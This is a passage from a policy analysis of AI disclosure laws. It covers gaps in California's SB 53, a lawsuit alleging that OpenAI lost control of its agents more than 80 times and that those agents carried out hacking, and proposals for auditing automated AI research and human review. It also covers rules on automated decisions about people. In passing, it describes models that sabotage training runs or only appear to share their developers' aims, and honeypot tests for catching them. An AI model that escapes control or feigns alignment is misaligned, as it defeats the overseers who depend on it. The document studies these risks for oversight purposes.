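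Anthropic probably still counts as a frontier developer, since one model above the threshold is enough and not all of its models fall below it. But SB 53's main requirements (the framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and incident reports) cover only models above the threshold. The law encourages companies to report incidents with other models but does not require it. Anthropic could therefore be a large frontier developer and have no duty to tell California anything about a model that its staff use every day. It publishes system cards for its Claude models, but SB 53 does not require them for models below the threshold.

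As training methods improve, a fixed threshold covers less. If developers needed a third as much computing power each year to reach the same level of ability, a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations one year would take about 7 × 10^25 the next. The law would no longer cover it, even though it would be equally dangerous.

Counting the operations is also hard. SB 53 includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it doesn't mention the computing power used to generate training data with another model. Two careful engineers could reach different totals for the same model, and Anthropic's way of counting may differ from the state's. Outsiders have to guess at figures that only the company holds. If a powerful model has no risk report, they therefore can't tell whether the law required one, which makes it another case of null compliance.

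California's legislature requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions in SB 53. The department must consider whether developers can know in advance that the law will apply to them, and how well outsiders can verify whether a model or developer is covered. Only the legislature can change the threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to implement SB 53, describes the choice of which companies to cover as one of those still open.

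Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover many of these models again, and probably some weaker ones too. The revenue test would still exempt small companies from the duties on internal use, but not from the basic transparency reports or incident reporting.

Kwon and Casper consider other triggers. A law could apply when a system does work that the organisation relies on, has access to sensitive infrastructure, or runs with reduced safeguards. These conditions are closer to the risk, but regulators would have to trust the company's description. A law could also apply when the total computing power a company uses to run a model passes a threshold. This would be easier to check and, unlike training compute, would reflect how much work the model does internally. But a company could pass the threshold by running a harmless model very often.

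### Allegations and enforcement so far

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident in its compliance.

A more detailed accusation followed in September, when the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times that year (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). In the framework that the law requires, published in May, OpenAI had committed to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. OpenAI mentioned no tiers in the documents for its next three major releases, GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

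OpenAI had instead assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. It told Fortune that this framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document described how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". That is a weak defence if OpenAI promised ratings in the newer document, because SB 53 requires a company to comply with the framework it publishes. OpenAI might have a better argument if it had made the assessments but not published them, though the law also requires companies to publish summaries of the results when they release a model.

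The Midas Project could make its case because both the promise and the apparent omission were public. Nobody outside the government could make such a case about internal use. Outsiders can read a company's promises about internal use in its framework, but not the summaries that would show whether the company kept them.

In August, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, and he served a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a coalition of 15 states that also demanded transparency from the company.

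California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models and tested them in an environment it should have known was flawed. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days after the attack began. The complaint also states that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

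That number seems to justify Kwon and Casper's concern about what regulators can find out. The state learned of it only after a victim outside the company raised the alarm and investigators started asking questions. Many of the 80 cases may have been minor, and perhaps none met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. If so, OpenAI could have complied fully with the duty to report incidents without the state knowing about any of them.

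Even a subpoena may not produce the missing information. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) describes a complaint that accuses OpenAI of obstruction. It alleges that the company answered the subpoena with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has yet decided whether the accusation is true.

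The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Its allegation that OpenAI broke its own internal policies may still overlap with SB 53, and California's unfair-competition law lets the state sue over business practices that violate other statutes. The choice suggests that older, general laws are more useful to a prosecutor than a reporting law that caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

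### Federal bills and the future of state laws

As of mid-September 2026, no federal law generally required AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it unless it leads to something other laws cover, such as a data breach, harm to consumers or a material effect on investors.

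Members of Congress had proposed to change this. One bill would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Unlike SB 53, it would not require an injury or evidence of a higher catastrophic risk before a company had to report, so it could cover events like the 80 losses of control at OpenAI. It could also produce many trivial reports unless the final text set a sensible threshold for reporting. Another proposal would let the commerce secretary demand evidence that companies were taking reasonable care to prevent harm.

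Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced an older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights, which is far more than any state receives. Kwon and Casper identify a flaw in how it treats internal use. The bill defines deployment as giving access to a system "outside the custody of the developer", and its main sanction is a ban on deploying without complying. The ban would therefore not affect a company that kept its best model for its own staff. The company would still have to hand over material on request, but the department might not know the model existed.

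Federal law could also displace the state laws. Wiley describes New York's law as in tension with the Trump administration's efforts to replace a patchwork of state rules with a single federal law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency.

California and New York can let companies meet the duty to report incidents by following an equivalent or stricter federal standard. In New York, a company that does so must send the state copies of its federal reports. Illinois accepts federal rules in place of its own only if the federal rules also require independent audits.

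None of this would protect the internal-use summaries from pre-emption. If Congress overrode the state laws and required companies to report only incidents, regulators would still hear about internal use when something went wrong, but no longer every three months.

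## What should a report on automated AI research contain?

Maheshwari and colleagues point out that California and New York leave developers wide discretion over what they report about internal use. Several groups have drafted more specific lists of what to include. The lists differ over whether a company should argue that an internal model is safe or measure how much of its research AI is doing. These are separate questions, because a model may do most of a company's research or hardly any of it, whether or not it is safe.

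### Arguing that a model is safe

In an April 2025 primer for Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, Stix and colleagues recommend that a company write a system card before it deploys a model internally, and share it with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. For Claude Mythos Preview, this would have meant a card six weeks before the public one. The primer was written before any of the state laws passed, and its recommendations are for companies, not lawmakers. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer companies access to energy and better security in return for the information. Staff would write the card before the model starts work, so they could describe the tasks they planned for it, but not how much research it ended up doing.

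Maheshwari and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, want companies to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The company has to consider both an AI system that misbehaves on its own initiative and an employee who misuses or steals an AI system. For each threat, it discusses means, motive and opportunity. For example, a company might concede that a model could sabotage a training run and has the access to do so, but argue that it behaved well in "honeypot" tests, which appear to give a model an unmonitored chance to misbehave.

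According to the guide, arguments about means will probably weaken as models improve. Arguments about opportunity are strongest when testers regularly try to get around the controls. The guide suggests that motive will matter most in the long run, although it is hard to measure because models sometimes only appear to share their developers' aims.

The guide covers any system that is riskier than anything the company has released, for example because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a way that makes misbehaviour harder to rule out. If such a system undermines the previous safety case, the company has 14 days to send the regulator an update. The company also reports every three months, in case many small changes have added up to a large one.

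Companies would also have to present the strongest counterarguments to their own conclusions and explain why they left out any of the listed kinds of evidence. Without an explanation, a reader can't tell whether a missing test was unnecessary or had an embarrassing result. METR gave such an explanation in its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5, stating that the model's limited abilities as an agent made certain sabotage tests unnecessary.

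The guide's safety standard is relative, which is a weakness. A company has to show that an internal system does not add meaningfully to the risk from publicly available AI. If a competitor releases a more dangerous model, the same internal system becomes easier to justify. The guide also doesn't cover a system if the company's staff use the same model as its customers, with the same safeguards, even if that system does most of the company's research.

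### Reporting on the research itself

Charnock and colleagues avoid that gap because they define internal deployment by what a model is used for. Their proposal covers any model that a developer uses to do AI research, generate training data, evaluate models or maintain core infrastructure, whether or not outsiders can also use it. It would therefore cover Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic both sold and relied on itself.

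For each of their four categories (capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance), they list questions that a developer should answer. Under usage, for instance, they ask whether agents generally run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days. They suggest giving priority to four disclosures:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond to them;
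- how the capabilities of internal models differ from those of public ones;
- which safety measures apply to internal models;
- what proportion of changes to the training process for frontier models a human expert reviews, and how.

Only the last of these is a number, so a company could answer the other three in terms too general to compare across reports. Charnock and colleagues prefer a standalone report to an extra section in a system card. A card covers the making of one model and would leave out research that did not contribute directly to it. The standalone report would be due after any significant change and at least every 90 days.

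The most detailed scheme for compulsory reporting is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August 2026. It adapts two forms that listed American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the quarterly 10-Q and the 8-K, which reports major events between quarters. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, had already proposed adding AI incidents to the 8-K. They wanted to inform investors about effects on a company's business, whereas ARI wants to inform the government about automated research.

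Under ARI's scheme, developers would file reports every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a material change in how far they had automated their research. The scheme covers developers that have trained or started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would report on their AI research as a whole, including work by models that took less computing power to train.

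The four-day rule would work best for sudden changes, such as a new model taking over a whole type of experiment. If agents' output grew tenfold in a year at a steady rate, it would rise about 21% a month. The company might not discover a material change on any particular day, but its quarterly filings would still show the growth.

ARI would penalise companies for knowingly false statements and for failing to keep the required records, but never for a truthful disclosure alone. That removes one reason to distort the figures. An honest filing could still lead to stricter reporting duties, depending on what the regulator finds when it follows up.

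The filings would be confidential. Companies would have to publish summaries only for the category of safety, evaluation and oversight, which ARI considers less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public than the other three. The government would publish aggregated reports on the rest.

In October, ARI followed the blueprint with a proposal that major developers disclose whether and how extensively they use their own AI to build new models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026). DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026) notes that a White House task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers at the time.

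| Proposal | When a report is due | Main contents | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stix and colleagues | Before internal deployment | Capabilities, test results, safety measures | Cleared staff and government agencies |
| Maheshwari and colleagues | Within 14 days of a change that undermines the safety case; otherwise every three months | Evidence on means, motive and opportunity | Regulators; the public gets a summary, without the part on insider threats |
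| Charnock and colleagues | After a significant change, and at least every 90 days | Capabilities, usage, safety mitigations, governance | The public gets an overview; regulators and trusted third parties get details |
| ARI | Every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a material change | Computing power used by autonomous work; extent and quality of human review | The federal government; the public gets summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight |

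### Code and completed tasks

A report that tracks automation needs measures that mean the same thing every quarter. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) examines 14 candidate measures and recommends using them in combination, because each has weaknesses that others can partly offset.

The share of code that AI writes is among the figures companies publish most readily. Chan and colleagues cite 50% for new code at Google in early 2026. By October, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cited reports of 75% or more from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The share is a reasonable guide to how quickly staff adopt the tools, but it becomes less informative as it nears 100%. When it rises nine percentage points, from 90% to 99%, the number of lines AI writes for each line a person writes rises 11-fold,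 from nine to 99.

A company could raise the reported share of its code written by AI by counting automatically generated test files, or lower it by crediting an engineer with every AI-written line that the engineer edited. An auditor could check the figure if software labelled each line's origin when the line was written, but would otherwise have little evidence to use months later. Chan and colleagues mention a labelling standard proposed by Cursor, which makes a coding tool.

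Task completion is closer to what matters, because it shows what agents can do without help. Maheshwari and colleagues suggest reporting the fraction of software engineering tasks that a model can solve in the company's own codebase, which may be much less tidy than a public benchmark. They acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to count and weight the tasks, or how much human review a task can involve and still count as autonomous. If an agent completes nine steps of a ten-step project and fails the last, the company could report either a failed project or 90% of steps completed.

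Companies can also raise their completion rate by delegating easier tasks, and the figures OpenAI publishes have this problem. An auditor could prevent this by fixing a sample of tasks in advance and scoring the results independently. Chan and colleagues propose a more ambitious test, in which people, AI systems and mixed teams attempt the same research tasks. This would also show whether people still improve the results. However, the company would have to recruit skilled researchers, which would be expensive, and their abilities would vary from one test to the next.

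### Researchers' own estimates

Surveys can cover work that code and task counts miss, such as choosing which experiment to run. Chan and colleagues suggest asking researchers how much AI speeds up each kind of task and how many hours a week it saves them. Such surveys are cheap, and companies already run them.

Survey answers depend heavily on the question. Maheshwari and colleagues want companies to specify whether a gain is in serial or parallel labour. A twofold gain could mean that each researcher works twice as fast (serial) or that the company has the equivalent of twice as many researchers (parallel). Working faster is usually worth more, because many research steps have to wait for earlier ones. Maheshwari and colleagues also suggest recording how long people take to answer each question, since very quick answers are probably careless.

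Even careful researchers may give misleading survey answers. Chan and colleagues point out that people get used to AI tools and expect more of them before calling a gain meaningful. Once AI has taken over a task completely, researchers may no longer think of the task as part of their job, so their answers could leave out the largest gains.

A company could inflate the figure by surveying its most enthusiastic users, or lower it by asking only about tasks at which AI is weak. An outside organisation could prevent both by choosing the sample and running the survey itself, but it couldn't check whether each answer was right. ARI would therefore accept developers' own estimates, such as the number of researcher-hours AI replaces, only as a supplement.

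Surveys may be more useful for comparing teams. Suppose researchers who train new models report a threefold gain, and safety researchers report a 1.5-fold gain. If both groups exaggerate in the same proportion, the first group's true gain is still twice the second's. That would suggest capabilities work is speeding up more than safety work, which is one of the main things Chan and colleagues want companies to track.

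### Computing power used by autonomous work

ARI wants filings to use measures that an auditor can check, starting with the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work in each category of research. A rising share would suggest that agents are running more of the research. Developers already have much of the data because they track computing power to control costs and plan training runs. Chan and colleagues suggest using software to sort the jobs that staff and agents submit to a computing cluster.

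The share of computing power that agents use depends on what else the company is doing. Suppose agents use 10 of a company's 100 units, or 10%. If the company adds a training run that takes another 100 units, the agents' share falls to 5%, although they are doing as much as before. Calculating the share separately for each category limits this problem. A new model that did the same work with half the computing power would also make research look less automated.

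A company could have an engineer click "approve" before each job and then classify autonomous work as supervised. An auditor could check the company's total use against bills and hardware records, which are hard to falsify, but would need detailed logs to decide how much of that use was autonomous. Of the measures discussed here, this is probably the easiest to audit for quantity, but it doesn't show whether the agents' work was important or good.

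Figures on computing power are among the most sensitive a report could contain. Chan and colleagues warn that they would reveal both a company's resources and how productively it uses them. They recommend that companies report these figures to governments confidentially, possibly with only industry-wide totals made public.

A cruder alternative is to report the cost of computing power as a percentage of all research spending. Companies already record both amounts for budgets and taxes, but the percentage also rises when chips become more expensive or the company trains a larger model.

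### How much of the work people review

The share of agents' outputs that people review gives more direct evidence about control. ARI would include it in every quarterly filing. It is easy to misread without the number of outputs, as two filings from an imaginary developer illustrate:

| | First filing | Later filing |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs per month | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share that people review | 20% | 4% |
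| Outputs reviewed | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Outputs not reviewed | 80,000 | 960,000 |
| Share of code written by AI | 90% | 90% |

The developer could truthfully announce that its staff now review twice as many outputs, and a critic could correctly reply that the review rate has fallen by four-fifths. The most important change is that 12 times as many outputs now go unreviewed. To keep the number of unreviewed outputs at 80,000, staff would have to review 92% of everything the agents produce. The share of code written by AI is the same in both filings, so readers couldn't detect any of these changes from that figure.

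Reviews may also become less thorough. If staff spend 10,000 hours a month on review in both periods, the average time per output falls from 30 minutes to 15.

Whether this is dangerous depends on how often the agents make serious mistakes. If one in 10,000 outputs has a serious defect, and the rate is the same for reviewed and unreviewed outputs, the number of unreviewed defective outputs rises from 8 a month to 96. To keep it at 8, the agents would have to make serious mistakes one-twelfth as often. Chan and colleagues therefore propose tracking defects by how severe they are, how long they took to find and what kind of review the output had received. Tracking them would take a lot of work, and companies would disagree about what counts as a defect in, say, a research paper. The results would also arrive late, since some defects take months to appear.

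A low review rate can be reasonable if people check the outputs that matter most. Reviewing every change to the system that trains the next model could be safer than reviewing a random fifth of all outputs, most of which may be harmless scripts. This is a good reason to ask specifically about changes to the training process, as Charnock and colleagues do.

The review rate is easy to manipulate unless a regulator defines what counts as one output. If the imaginary developer bundled its unreviewed outputs into batches of ten and counted each batch as one, it would report 96,000 unreviewed outputs instead of 960,000. Its review rate would rise from 4% to 29%, even though nobody had reviewed any more work. The developer could also count a two-second approval as a review.

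An auditor could pick a sample of outputs and look for records of who opened each one, how long they spent on it and what they changed. ARI would also assess the quality of oversight against criteria the regulator sets in advance. These include whether people can and do step in before an output enters the wider research process, whether the volume and speed of outputs leave them time to review each one properly, and whether they have enough information to do so. The imaginary developer might fail because its staff had too many outputs to review, even if they were conscientious.

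### Whether anyone understands the work

People can review an output without understanding it. Bodkin and colleagues point out that, under Anthropic's definition, Claude can lead a task even if the person supervising it doesn't understand the work. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

Bodkin and colleagues also examined leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found them producing more code while people wrote fewer review comments per line. Code from fleets of automated accounts received far fewer comments per line. Comments are only a rough sign of attention, since good code may need few, and practices inside AI companies may differ. But in randomised experiments that they cite, developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at finding bugs, and on average they were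 not significantly more efficient.

Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", which resemble the oral defence of a thesis. An independent auditor selects a piece of research, such as a change to how the company trains its models. Hundreds of agents may have produced the research, but the people responsible for it must explain it without help from AI. Between them, they must thoroughly understand its design, implementation and process, and be familiar with its main findings. They don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does, beyond what is generally known in the field.

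If staff fail an audit, they would have to stop developing that piece of work and hold back any release that depends on it until they fix the problem. After repeated failures, their unit would lose its authority to release anything. Staff could cram before an audit, but they would at least learn more about their own work. The larger limitation is that auditors could examine only a small sample of what agents produce.

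Bodkin and colleagues report that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has proposed a level at which its published automation figures would trigger limits. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, suggests setting thresholds for the automated research activities most likely to pose severe risks. A company that exceeded a threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as developing new applications for AI.

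The right threshold would be hard to set. Chan and colleagues describe a company that has automated almost all of its research but still depends on people for one step, such as deciding what to study. Automating that step could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the measures. Thresholds would also give companies more reason to understate automation. Chan and colleagues already consider this a risk because companies would collect most of the data themselves, and they suggest that companies hire outside organisations to collect some of it by a standard method.

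## What must firms disclose when AI helps decide about people?

Laws about consequential decisions apply based on how a decision affects people rather than how powerful the model is, so they can cover a simple scoring formula as well as a large language model. Depending on the law, a firm may have to tell people before it uses a tool on them, explain its decision after turning them down, or assess the tool's risks and report to a regulator.

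Most notice duties written for AI have not started yet. Illinois employers have had to give notice since January 2026. Duties start in California and Colorado on January 1, 2027, in Connecticut on October 1, 2027, and under the EU's AI Act on December 2, 2027. Older laws on credit and data protection already apply.

### Notice before the decision

Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education and public benefits, with separate rules for most insurers and health-care providers. A firm must give people a "clear and conspicuous" notice that it has used or will use an automated tool in a decision about them, and tell them how to find out more. A prominent public notice or link close to where people apply is enough. A public notice also helps outsiders such as journalists, who can read it on a careers page without applying for a job. But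 a single notice for everybody can be vague, and a cautious firm may post one even if its tool rarely affects decisions.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) require more detail. A firm must explain the specific purpose of the tool, and can't just say that it uses the tool "to make a significant decision". It must also explain which categories of personal information affect the tool's output and how the firm uses that output.

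Californians can also opt out, but the exceptions are large. A firm doesn't have to offer an opt-out if people can appeal to someone with the authority to overturn the decision. An employer can also refuse if it uses the tool only to assess how well applicants would do the job, and if the tool works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The employer has to name the exception it relies on but doesn't have to show applicants any test results to support it.

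Illinois requires employers to give notice when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. The statute does not specify the content or form of the notice, as Inside Privacy's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Seeks Public Comment* (2026) points out. In May 2026 the state proposed rules that would have required employers to describe how they use AI and what kinds of data it takes into account, according to Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Proposes Notice Rules for AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The state's Department of Human Rights temporarily withdrew the proposal within weeks. Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) notes that the duty to give notice remained in effect, so employers had to comply without knowing what the notice should contain.

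From October 2027, Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 will require employers to give notice when a tool makes an employment decision or is a "substantial factor" in it. The act also requires employers to report whether mass layoffs result from AI. According to Ogletree Deakins, only the state attorney general can enforce the notice requirement. Epstein Becker Green's *Connecticut Joins Growing Number of States Regulating Workplace AI* adds that, until the end of 2027, the attorney general must first give employers a chance to fix a violation. This protection will therefore cover only the first three months of the notice requirement.

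In the EU, Article 26 of the AI Act covers organisations that use high-risk systems, a category that includes many tools for recruitment, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. Employers will have to inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. Any organisation that uses one to make or help make decisions about people will have to tell those people. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier postponed them to December 2, 2027 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*).

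### Reasons after the decision

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It can't simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and disclose any credit score it used. Applicants can sue a lender that breaks the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

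These credit rules apply whether a person or a machine made the decision, so a lender can't escape them by arguing that its staff barely relied on software. For the same reason, the letter doesn't have to mention AI. An applicant may learn that her income was too low for the loan without learning that a model made that judgement.

Colorado's law requires a firm to describe an adverse decision, and the tool's role in it, within 30 days. The firm must also explain how to request the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used. The law doesn't expressly require the firm to give its main reasons. A lender can use its federal letter to comply with both laws, but only if the letter also contains what Colorado requires. A rejected borrower in Colorado should therefore learn both the lender's reasons and the tool's role.

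People in Colorado can also ask the firm to correct inaccurate data and to have a person reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have the authority to override the tool, must look at the primary evidence and must not defer to the tool by default. But firms have to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the law does not define. An employer that rejects thousands of people might argue that reviewing each case would cost too much.

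As in Connecticut, only the attorney general can enforce these disclosure duties. Until 2030, a firm usually gets 60 days to fix a violation before the state can sue, unless the firm broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first budget year and assumed the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a firm makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) explains what this phrase requires. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month, after an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. But the information the company later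 gave her, including a score, showed that her credit standing was very good. The company also told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

The Court decided that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a lender could say that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had lived at her address for two more years. If the Vienna court found that the real profile differed from the score CK had received, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain the difference.

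The company had argued that its methods were a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company making this argument must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. In California and Colorado, firms decide for themselves what to leave out as a trade secret, although Colorado requires them to tell the person when they withhold something.

CK could demand an explanation from the scoring company, Dun & Bradstreet, because of an earlier judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that producing a score counts as an automated decision if another firm "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Without that ruling, the phone operator could have said it didn't know how the score worked, and Dun & Bradstreet could have said it hadn't decided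 anything.

Article 86 of the AI Act goes further than the GDPR because it also applies when a person makes the final decision with the help of a high-risk system. The affected person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. It is unclear whether this right already applies. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the postponement as covering the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the postponed part includes the rules that define high-risk systems, so a firm could argue that nobody can use the right before December 2027.

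### What regulators receive

Colorado's original AI Act, signed in 2024, would have given the state much more information than its replacement will. The original required impact assessments and reports to the attorney general about known or foreseeable risks of discrimination. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the new law drops both, along with the duty to have a risk management policy.

Colorado's original act never took effect. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that its start date had been moved from February to June 30, 2026, before a federal court blocked enforcement on April 27. The attorney general had agreed not to enforce it that summer while the replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026). The governor signed the replacement on May 14. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower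 Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that a pending legal challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay the new law too.

California still requires a firm to assess the risks before it starts using an automated tool for a significant decision. The firm must record the tool's logic and limitations, how it will use the output, and the harm the tool might do to people's privacy, which can include discrimination. This duty covers more situations than California's duty to give notice. For example, an employer that systematically monitors job applicants and uses software to infer their abilities or reliability must assess the risks even if a person makes the final decision.

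By April 1, 2028, firms must tell the California Privacy Protection Agency how many of these assessments they carried out in 2026 and 2027, for which kinds of activity, and which categories of personal information were involved. An executive must confirm under penalty of perjury that the firm carried out the assessments. The agency will not routinely see the full reports, but it or the attorney general can demand them, and the firm must then hand them over within 30 days. The filings give officials a list of firms to question, but the list includes only firms that have concluded that the rules cover them.

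Article 27 of the AI Act will require some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights and report the results to a regulator. This duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. Most private employers are exempt, so an EU regulator will routinely receive results for a bank's credit model but not for a retailer's hiring software.

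### How much does the tool have to matter?

These duties, except for the credit rules, depend on how large a part the tool plays in a decision. The table applies five legal tests to an employer that uses software to screen CVs. Some of the answers are uncertain because courts have rarely ruled on most of these tests.

| How the employer uses the software | GDPR: "solely" automated | California: "substantially replace" | Connecticut: "substantial factor" | Colorado: "materially influence" | Illinois draft: "influences or facilitates" |
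|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It rejects everyone below a cut-off score | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A manager approves its ranking without reading the CVs | Probably covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A recruiter reads every CV but gives the score a lot of weight | Possibly covered | Not covered | Probably covered | Covered | Covered |
| A recruiter uses the score only to break ties | Not covered | Not covered | Unclear | Probably covered | Covered |
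| It summarises CVs without scoring them | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered | Usually not covered | Possibly covered |

California's test was broader in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024), which also covered tools whose output was a "key factor" in a person's decision. Governor Gavin Newsom urged caution, and the agency narrowed the definition, according to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. The final rules leave out a tool if a reviewer knows how to interpret its output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

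This exemption gives firms a reason to involve a competent person, which may lead to better decisions. But applicants would receive no notice even if that person agreed with the software 99 times out of 100. The exemption makes sense in a rule meant to prevent unsupervised automation, but it is much harder to justify in one meant to tell people where firms use AI.

Under Colorado's test, the AI's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome. A firm has to give notice in advance, when it often can't know whether a score will change the outcome for a particular applicant. The easiest solution is to post a notice for everyone.

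Several of these laws have a gap in how they cover AI-written summaries. Suppose a language model condenses a four-page CV into five lines and leaves out the applicant's most relevant job. The recruiter may reject her as a result, even though the software never scored or ranked anyone. Colorado generally exempts tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review. Brightmine's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) describes Connecticut's definition as covering output such as predictions, recommendations, classifications, rankings and scores. A separate bill, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Automated Decision Systems Protections for Employees* (2026), used the much wider phrase "assists in making", which would be more likely to include summaries.

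If the test were wide enough to cover every use of software, nearly every employer would post a notice, and applicants would learn little from it. A narrow test makes each notice more informative but leads to more null compliance, because applicants can't see how much weight a recruiter gave to a score. The credit rules avoid this problem by requiring a notice when a lender refuses credit, so a rejected borrower who never receives one has good reason to think that the lender broke the law.

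### One job applicant in two states

Suppose 400 people apply for a job in 2027. Software scores each applicant out of 100, and a recruiter reads only the 20 highest-scoring applications. One applicant scores 61, comes 143rd and is rejected. If the employer is large enough for California's privacy law to cover it, both California's and Colorado's rules apply, because her score alone determined that nobody would read her application.

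| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | A notice or link saying that the employer uses an automated tool | A notice explaining the tool's purpose, the kinds of information it uses and the role of its score |
| After the rejection, without asking | A description of the decision and the tool's role | No further explanation |
| If she asks | The tool's name, version and developer; types and sources of data; a way to correct errors; possibly a human review | How the tool processed her information, which may include her score; how the employer used the result |
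| What may stay hidden | Her score and the main reasons for it | The name of the tool and its developer |

The developer's name could help someone like Derek Mobley, who alleged that many employers had rejected him through the same company's software. The score would be more useful to an applicant who wants to know how close she came to an interview. Neither state requires the employer to tell her how other applicants scored, how often the tool makes mistakes, or whether it rejects women more often than men.

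Suppose the recruiter instead spends one minute on each of the 400 applications, with the score on the screen, and chooses the same 20 people. This takes less than seven hours. If the minute counts as genuine review and analysis, California's notice and access rules for automated decisions no longer apply. Colorado's rules still apply, because the score influenced the result. The Californian applicant receives the same rejection either way and can't tell whether the employer owed her an explanation.

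### Do people receive and use these notices?

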